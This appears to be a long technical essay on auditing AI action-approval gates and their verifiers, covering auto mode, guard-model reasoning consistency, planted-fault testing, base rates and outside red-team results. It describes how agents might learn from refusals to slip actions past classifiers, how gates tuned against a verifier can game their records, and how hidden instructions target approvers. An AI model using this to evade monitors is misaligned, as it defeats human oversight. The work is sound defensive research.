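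A consistency check can fail for the same reason as a gate. If it pairs cases by the text of the request, it will match a dangerous task with a harmless one that has similar wording, and it will pass a gate that gives both the same verdict.

Unlike auto mode, CAPER also exposes its approver to text that may have been written to influence it, because the approver reads tool outputs and part of what the command prints. Wu and colleagues instruct the model to treat this material as evidence and ignore any instructions in it, but they didn't test it against an attacker who planted such text. Running a command in advance also works only if the system can undo it, so for an email an equivalent check would have to inspect the finished message before it is sent.

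### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

Some gates write down their reasoning before they decide, so a verifier can check that reasoning too. Wang and colleagues studied guard models of this kind and found that the verdict doesn't always follow from the reasoning, which they call the *deliberation-to-enforcement gap*. In *under-enforcement*, the guard identifies a request as harmful but labels it safe. In *over-enforcement*, the guard labels a request unsafe even though its reasoning supports allowing it.

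ConsisGuard, their method for closing the gap, has two parts. In the first, a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the policy, a text and the correct verdict, and writes reasoning that leads to that verdict. A model then scores the reasoning from 1 to 10 on two criteria:

score = *λ* × grounding + (1 − *λ*) × entailment.

Grounding measures whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly, entailment measures whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, and *λ* sets their relative weight. The guard trains only on examples with high scores.

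This teaches the guard to write reasoning that fits its verdicts, but the guard could still reach a verdict in some other way and write the reasoning to match. The second part of the training therefore works on the network's internal activity. Wang and colleagues used *causal tracing*, a method for finding which components of a network affect a given output, to identify the components most involved in reasoning and in deciding. They summarised the activity of each group as a vector, *r* for reasoning and *v* for the verdict, and computed reference vectors *r*\* and *v*\* from high-scoring examples. Training then penalises

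‖*r* − *r*\*‖² + ‖*v* − *v*\*‖² + *η*‖(*v* − *r*) − (*v*\* − *r*\*)‖².

The first two terms keep each vector close to its reference. The third, weighted by *η*, penalises changes in the relation between the vectors.

The table gives results for a guard built on Qwen2.5 7B. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 100 is a perfect score. The consistency score is the model-generated score described above.

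| Guard | F1, prompts | F1, responses | Consistency, prompts | Consistency, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.94 | 68.05 | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| First part only | 81.10 | 80.78 | 9.11 | 9.09 |
| Both parts | 81.58 | 81.65 | 9.39 | 9.41 |
| Preference training instead of the second part | 80.69 | 80.88 | 9.65 | 9.71 |
| GuardReasoner 8B, an earlier reasoning guard | 80.82 | 81.22 | – | – |

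Almost all of the improvement in F1 came from the first part. The full method scored less than one point above GuardReasoner on each task. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to know whether differences this small are real.

The consistency scores are weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of score to select the training examples and to evaluate the result, so the guard may partly have learned to write outputs that the scoring model rates highly. The guard with preference training, which learns from comparisons between better and worse outputs, had the highest consistency scores but a lower F1 than the full method. The paper also gives two averages for the untrained guard on prompts, 8.02 in one comparison and 8.39 in another, and this difference of 0.37 is larger than the 0.28 that the second part appears to add. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may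 reflect the evaluator's biases and would be stronger with more human validation.

ConsisGuard also compares each verdict only with the reasoning given for it. Thursday's denial follows from the reason the office agent's gate gave, so it would score well on entailment even if that reason is wrong.

### Reading the reasons or withholding them

Whether a verifier should read the gate's reasons depends on which faults it is meant to find.

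| Fault in the gate's decision | Verifier with the reasons | Verifier without the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons support an allow, but the gate denied. | Can find it | Can find it only if the verdict is wrong |
| The reasons rely on a condition that isn't in the rule. | Can find it | Can find it only if the verdict is wrong |
| The reasons misread the message, and the verdict follows from them. | May accept the misreading | Can find it by reading the message itself |

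A verifier that doesn't see the gate's reasons can't detect a right verdict reached for a wrong reason. The same reason could produce a wrong verdict next time. If the gate denies a file of customer names because "the quarter has not closed", it will probably allow a similar file once the quarter closes.

A verifier that sees the reasons for a gating decision can find a fault in them, but a false reason may also persuade it. People can be persuaded too. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people whether a model's explanation contained an error. Participants reported an error in 47.0% of explanations with neutral wording but only 40.5% of those with confident wording. These rates seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

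A company can get most of both benefits by splitting the check in two. The verifier first answers the question from the message and file alone, and the system stores its answer so that the gate's reasons can't influence it. A second call then compares those reasons with the rule, the stored answer and the verdict. This arrangement follows from the evidence above, but none of these studies tested it on a gate's past decisions.

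Anthropic, discussing auto mode, says that a classifier that judges only actions can stop a harmful action even if the agent conceals its reasons, and that a separate monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can detect bad intentions behind actions that look harmless.

### Errors of omission

A gate can also err by omitting a step. Suppose a company works with two people called Dana, one at Acme and one at a rival firm. A user writes, "Send Dana the Q3 summary," and the gate allows a message to the Dana at Acme. It records that the user named a recipient and that the file holds no customer data. Both entries are true, but the gate should have deferred and had someone ask which Dana the user meant.

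Park and colleagues' results suggest that a model verifier would often miss this. They took sound explanations of moral judgements about images and short texts and introduced one of three errors. An *omission* removed a necessary step, a *contradiction* made the explanation conflict with itself, and a *hallucination* added an invented detail. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected 30% to 68% of the omissions, 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the hallucinations. People also found omissions hardest, detecting 39% of them and about two-thirds of the other errors.

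An omission leaves nothing on the page to point at. To detect one, the reader has to know what should have been there.

Repeating the check helped only a little. When Park and colleagues ran it five times on a smaller set, the verifier caught omissions in 28.4% of the calls and missed 58% of the omissions all five times. Changing the question made a much larger difference.

| Question | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught | Sound explanations flagged |
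|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a factual or logical error? | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Is there an omission, a contradiction or a hallucination? (with definitions) | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| As above, with an instruction to check for a missing premise | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Defining the kinds of error more than doubled the share of omissions caught, without raising the false alarm rate. When also told to look for a missing premise, the verifier caught a few more omissions, but it flagged half of the sound explanations and missed more of the other errors. If these rates held for the office agent, and its gate had failed to ask in 20 of 1,000 decisions, the verifier would find about 16 of those failures with the second question and raise 196 false alarms. With the third question, it would find 18 and raise 490 false alarms.

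The rates may well differ for gating decisions, which usually depend on a short rule rather than a moral judgement about a picture. A short rule makes omissions easier to handle, because the company can list what must be settled before sending. The decision record could have a field for how the gate identified the recipient, with a quotation from the user's message. A program can detect an empty field, so the model only has to decide whether "Dana" identifies one person in the company's address book.

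Matched cases can also expose omissions. If the gate asked which Dana was meant in one case but not in a matched one, the verifier can find the missing question by comparing the two records, without having to infer it from one record alone. This fails if the gate never asks, because both records then lack the question.

### When the verifier and the gate disagree

If the verifier overrules the gate, nobody has checked the new verdict. The company could instead adopt whichever verdict is stricter. For a flip, this turns an allow and a deny into two denials. That removes the inconsistency, but both denials are wrong if the right verdict was to allow.

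It is usually better to have a person decide, and to ask more urgently when the harm is greater. If the action is still pending and can't be undone, the system can hold it until someone answers. Otherwise, the verifier can add the case to a list for later review. The person should see both requests and the disputed question, but not either model's verdict or explanation.

The verifier should also be able to report "unknown". When auto mode's classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, which is a sensible default for a gate, but a verifier that reviews past decisions has nothing to block. Forcing it to choose would make borderline cases, such as the "one retailer in Leeds", look like errors. The company should count the unknowns alongside the errors, because a verifier that abstains on every hard case will seem more accurate than it is.

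When the classifier blocks an action in auto mode, Claude is told, usually with the name of the rule the action broke, and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This makes false alarms much less disruptive, since most only cause another attempt. Wu and colleagues also return a reason with each block. In one of their tasks, a deployment tool would have overwritten a source file. After the block, the agent copied the files itself and completed the task safely.

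Repeated attempts also give the agent more chances to get a bad action through. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real figure is probably lower if the agent simply repeats itself, because a classifier that blocks one version of an action will often block the next. It could be higher if the agent learns from each refusal how to make the action look acceptable.

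A consistency check would be especially useful for repeated attempts at the same action in one session. If the user has said nothing new between attempts, the classifier shouldn't block the first and allow the second. A verifier could check whether each allowed action would have the same effect as a recently blocked one. If the classifier blocked a force-push and then allowed a script that does the same thing, the verifier could hold the script for the user to review.

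## Auditing the verifier

A verifier may report no conflicts because the gate is consistent or because the verifier misses every inconsistency. Telling these apart requires testing the verifier on real inconsistencies to measure its miss rate and on sound decisions to measure its false alarm rate.

### Planting inconsistencies

Real faults are hard to collect. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions for testing auto mode's classifier, because for each one Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to capture and label it. A tester can get more by planting faults, that is, by altering sound material so that it contains a known inconsistency.

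*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants errors in scientific manuscripts. One error changes a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the abstract but leaves 2.25 in the results. Another reverses a statement that the training and test data don't overlap but leaves the description of the separate data sets. The tester knows that each altered manuscript contradicts itself, because the passage that conflicts with the error is still there.

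For the office agent, a tester could copy the log, find two matched requests that the gate allowed, and change one verdict to a denial. The tester should also write a plausible reason for the denial. Otherwise the verifier could catch the fault because the reason doesn't fit the verdict, which is easier than finding a real flip like Thursday's. The tester should then recompute the hashes in the copied log, or the verifier may detect the tampering instead of the inconsistency.

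The resulting miss rate applies only to the kinds of fault the tester planted. Auto mode's classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks and 17% of real overeager actions. Synthetic faults may be easier to catch, but the two sets also contain different kinds of action, so the comparison can't show how much easier. Modelling the planted faults on flips that users have reported would make the miss rate more representative of real faults.

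### Deciding a sample again

To measure false alarms, people can decide a random sample of real cases again without seeing the verifier's findings. The sample has to include decisions that the verifier passed, because reviewing only its flags shows how many flags are mistaken but not how many errors it missed.

An audit can sample small groups more heavily than large ones and then weight the results by group size. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) audited a classifier that judges whether a coding agent's built-in controls can enforce the security rules its users write. Two people labelled 180 items, 60 from each of the classifier's three groups, without seeing the classifier's labels or each other's. Each item from the largest group stood for about 63 items in the full collection, and each item from the smallest for 2.4. The classifier's estimate that built-in controls covered 16.6% of the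 rules was well above what the human labels supported. Weighting makes the results sensitive to single items in the largest group, where one missed fault counts as about 63.

The labels can also be wrong. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes written by agents. All the changes had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but a stricter set of tests marked 60 as wrong and 30 as correct. After the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels against seven written rules and changed 11. The reviewers in this study are gates, but an audit of a verifier would work the same way.

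The audit covered every label because rechecking only the disputed ones would have made the reviewers look too accurate. When a reviewer disagrees with a label, correcting the label can only raise the reviewer's measured accuracy. The errors that would lower it are in the cases where the reviewer and the label agree.

| Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
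| Wrong changes accepted (misses) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 25 of 55 (45%) |
| Correct changes rejected (false alarms) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |

These counts imply that all 11 corrections favoured Opus at this setting. Opus may have been right each time, but language-model agents applied the rules before the three authors checked the results, and those agents may have misread some of the same code. Two of the authors also work for a company that uses this kind of reviewer as a gate.

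Even the corrected labels are uncertain. Another model judged that the original bug report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong changes, and didn't require it for 32. Some of the measured misses may therefore be correct decisions.

Across the three models and three effort settings, the reviewers missed 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. Opus missed 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort. A miss rate therefore applies only to the model and effort setting it was measured on, so a company that lowers the setting to save money needs to measure the rate again.

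Repeated runs help to explain why a verifier misses planted faults. More runs will probably catch a fault that it misses in two runs out of five, but a fault that it misses every time is a blind spot that more runs won't fix. Shen and colleagues reran Opus on 20 changes at high effort, and all of its verdicts stayed the same. With so few repeats, the true rate at which verdicts change could still be as high as 16%, but most of Opus's misses look like blind spots.

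### When inconsistencies are rare

Suppose the office agent's verifier compares each of 100,000 decisions with a matching earlier one, and 200 of these comparisons contain a real inconsistency. The verifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,178 | 98,822 | 100,000 |

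Only 180 of the 1,178 flags, or 15%, mark real inconsistencies. Sound decisions outnumber inconsistent ones by about 500 to 1, so even a small false alarm rate can produce more false flags than real ones. Catching all 200 inconsistencies would raise the share of real flags only to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 64%.

The share of flagged decisions is also a poor estimate of how inconsistent the gate is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the relation for content moderation. If *θ* is the true share of faults, *r* the share of faults the checker catches and *f* its false alarm rate, then

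share flagged = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

In the example, the share of decisions flagged is 1.178%, almost six times the true fault rate of 0.2%. False alarms and misses cancel out only when the fault rate *θ* equals *f*/(1 − *r* + *f*), which is about 9% here. When faults are rarer than that, the share flagged is higher than the fault rate.

The company could solve the equation for *θ*, but the answer is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the company assumes a rate of 1%, it will estimate 312 inconsistencies instead of 200 when the true rate is 1.1%, and 88 when it is 0.9%. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 sound decisions. It is much easier to have people review the 1,178 flags. They would confirm 180, and dividing that by the 90% catch rate from the planted faults gives 200.

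Reading the passed decisions is less productive. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among answers that nobody reviews:

error rate among unreviewed answers = *π*(1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*).

Here *π* is the overall error rate, *R* is the share of errors that the check selects for review, and *b* is the share of all answers it selects. With *π* = 0.2%, *R* = 90% and *b* = 1.178%, the result is 0.02%, or one inconsistency in about 4,900 passed decisions. A person who reads 1,000 passed decisions will probably find no inconsistencies. By the rule of three, finding none would still allow up to about 300 inconsistencies among the passed decisions, more than the whole log contained. A sample of passed decisions can expose a verifier that misses nearly all the inconsistencies of a very inconsistent gate, but measuring a 10% miss rate requires planted faults.

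### Estimating the faults nobody found

Two verifiers can give a rough estimate of the faults that both missed. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes the method to the mathematician George Pólya, who applied it to two people proofreading the same text. Suppose there are *e* errors, the first reader finds a share *p* of them and the second finds a share *q*. If they work independently, they find *a* = *pe* and *b* = *qe* errors, and both find about *c* = *pqe*. The unknown shares cancel:

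*ab*/*c* = *e*.

Suppose verifier A finds 60 inconsistencies, verifier B finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, after people have removed the false alarms. B found half of A's 60, which suggests that B finds half of all inconsistencies. Since B found 50, the estimated total is 60 × 50/30 = 100. Together the verifiers found 80 different inconsistencies, so about 20 remain unfound.

The estimate is too low if the verifiers tend to miss the same inconsistencies. Suppose the log contains another 100 that neither verifier can recognise, because both misread the same indirect phrasing. The two lists don't change, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 200 and the verifiers have missed 120.

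In this example, the correlation between the verifiers' misses is 0.38, which is realistic. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between AI systems' detections of errors planted in astrophysics papers. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

The earlier formula for joint misses also applies to joint detections, so it gives the total that would produce the same two lists at different correlations.

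| Error correlation | Total inconsistencies | Unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 110 | 30 |
| 0.21 | 128 | 48 |
| 0.39 | 211 | 131 |

As the correlation approaches 0.55, the total grows without limit. The company can't tell from the lists alone which row is right, so it should treat 20 as a minimum unless it has reason to think the verifiers' errors are independent. Planted faults can help, because the tester knows how many of them both verifiers missed. If the verifiers specialise in different things, for instance one in recipients and the other in file contents, the correlation may be negative and the estimate too high.

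### Outside tests of auto mode

Companies can also pay outsiders to test their checkers, or run the tests themselves on their own data. Anthropic has published results of both kinds for auto mode. Those tests were of a gate, but the same questions about funding, test cases and publication would apply to tests of a verifier.

| | Apollo Research | Trajectory Labs | Re-graded sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
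| Who paid | Neither company says | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Where the cases came from | Apollo put synthetic attacks into real coding sessions | Test scenarios withheld from Anthropic | Real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system |
| What was published | Anthropic's summary figures, and Apollo's lessons without figures | Anthropic's summary figures | Anthropic's summary figures |

In its two-week pilot, Apollo shared one set of successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld another for the re-test. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. A fix can therefore create new misses, and a tester who repeats only the failed cases won't see them.

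The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and withheld attacks combined, so the improvement partly reflects attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the classifier originally missed 12% of the withheld attacks too, the other figures imply that it now misses about 8% of them (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%).

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes questions that came up in the pilot, such as whether a gate should intervene when an agent makes a risky change or only when the agent publishes it. Apollo sells a monitoring product, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such systems need testing.

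Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions hidden in outside material could take over an agent. Each of 72 scenarios ran ten times against three Claude models with auto mode on, and no attack succeeded. Because the ten runs of a scenario aren't independent, the rule of three should use 72 cases rather than 720. This gives an upper limit of about 4%, rather than 0.4%, on the attack success rate for scenarios like these.

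The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. Willison (2026) reports on his blog that, within weeks, a researcher using his own test case got harmful code past auto mode.

Anthropic re-graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

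Unlike the two outside tests, this analysis uses real sessions. But the sample leaves out any harm that the safety system missed, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common with auto mode (0.072% of all sessions against 0.063%). Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions, and it reports no human check of the model's ratings. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

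Apollo's test provides the best evidence of the three on whether the classifier improved, because it used cases Anthropic hadn't seen and compared the classifier before and after the changes. The evidence would be stronger if Apollo had published the results itself.

### Tuning a gate against its verifier

Developers use a verifier's reports to improve the gate, but this makes later reports less informative. Suppose the gate has 200 inconsistencies, the verifier finds 180 of them, and the developers fix all 180 without causing new ones. The verifier now reports nothing, because the remaining 20 are the ones it can't find. It misses all of the gate's actual inconsistencies, even though it may still miss only 10% of those planted to test it.

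Tuning can also favour changes that only look like improvements. The office agent's gate might learn to record "recipient unclear" whenever it denies a request. Monday's and Thursday's records would then no longer seem to match, so the verifier would stop reporting the flip.

Using several verifiers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a system that produces *K* candidates, has *J* judges score them, and keeps the one with the highest average. The winner is partly the best candidate and partly the one that the judges overrate most. If each judge's error has variance *σ*² and the average correlation between judges' errors is *ρ*, the error in their average score has variance

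*v* = *σ*²(1/*J* + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*).

Provided that extreme errors are suitably rare, the winner's expected overrating is at most

√(2*v* ln *K*),

apart from any bias that affects all candidates equally. With 32 candidates, *σ* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this limit is 2.63 for one judge and 2.08 for four. However many judges the company adds, it can't fall below 1.86, because averaging doesn't cancel the errors they share. Trying more candidates raises the limit, although slowly.

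In one test, five judges scored 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Five judges still chose slightly better than one. The models were small, and the one writing the answers was rarely right, so stronger systems could give quite different figures.

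Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those for an answer that really is that much better. Finding the error requires an outside standard, such as a person's decision or an exact calculation. That standard can be wrong too, and its random errors will look like errors that all the judges share. Two standards that err for unrelated reasons can separate the standards' errors from the judges' shared ones, which is a reason to use an exact check and a person instead of two similar models.

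The simplest defence is a set of cases that the developers never see and whose results they can't use to choose between versions. Suppose a company tests 32 versions of a gate on 100 pairs each, and every version has a true flip rate of 10%. The best result will typically be about four flips, just by luck, so the company would think it had cut the flip rate by more than half. It should choose a version with one set of cases and measure its flip rate with another.

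Once developers have studied a failure on a withheld case, they can fix that case without fixing the general fault, so the tester should retire the case and write a new one. Comparing results on exposed and withheld cases helps to show whether this is happening. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which plants faults in the recorded evidence behind research claims, made this comparison for two language-model judges. One judge caught 60% of the faults exposed during development and 63% of the withheld ones, and the other caught 56% and 59%. Overfitting would have produced lower rates on the withheld faults, although all the faults came from the same two papers.

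The company should also repeat the audit whenever it changes the gate, the verifier or the policy. A new gate may make errors of a kind the verifier was never tested on, and a new rule can make old labels wrong. Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests when a developer releases a new version of a monitor, or when the models under supervision become riskier. A tester should rerun the old planted faults along with new ones, since an updated version may miss something the previous one caught.

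### Who checks the checker

Every audit described here depends on another checker, such as the person who labels a sample or the program that compares the results. That checker can also be wrong, and testing it requires another checker. The process has to end somewhere, and there are three reasonable places to stop.

If the verifier is a small enough program, people can check it completely. The office agent's rule depends on two yes-or-no facts, whether the user named the recipient and whether the file holds customer data. There are only four combinations, so a person can work out the right verdict for each and confirm that the program returns it. After that, another checker would add little.

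Such programs can be much more reliable than language models at the tasks they cover. In *From Prose to Properties*, a program detected all 553 planted faults. Two language-model judges given the same evidence detected 342 and 319, and the lower-scoring judge had a calculator. The faults were alterations to recorded evidence, which a program can detect by recalculating results. Replaying decisions is similar to auditing altered logs, but determining whether Thursday's message names a recipient is a different kind of task, so a small program can't settle that disputed fact.

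People can settle what the rule means, because it belongs to the company. If the staff responsible for the rule agree that "Dana at Acme needs the Q3 summary, pass it on" names a recipient, their reading is final. They can still make mistakes when they apply the rule to many cases, and the base-rate problem affects them too.

Suppose people review 10,000 random decisions, 20 of which are inconsistent. They recognise all 20 but also wrongly mark 0.5% of the sound decisions as inconsistent, which brings the total to about 70 labelled faults. A verifier that catches 90% of the real faults flags 18 of the 20 and perhaps one of the 50 false ones. Measured against these labels, it appears to miss almost three-quarters of the faults. A second person should therefore confirm each fault, without knowing what the first decided, before it counts against the verifier. The question reviewers are asked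 also matters, since the two judges in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* agreed closely about refusals but much less about harm.

A third option is to stop at an outside auditor. An auditor is no more certain to be right than the company's own staff, but it has less reason to overlook a fault, as long as its fee and future work don't depend on a good result. It also needs enough access. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much agent defences leave open, could test auto mode only inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source. The classifier would judge an action only after the agent proposed it. When the agent didn't, the researchers got no verdict, so they scored auto mode on fewer cases than the other systems. An auditor who can send cases directly to the verifier avoids this gap, and can publish the retired cases so that others can repeat the test.
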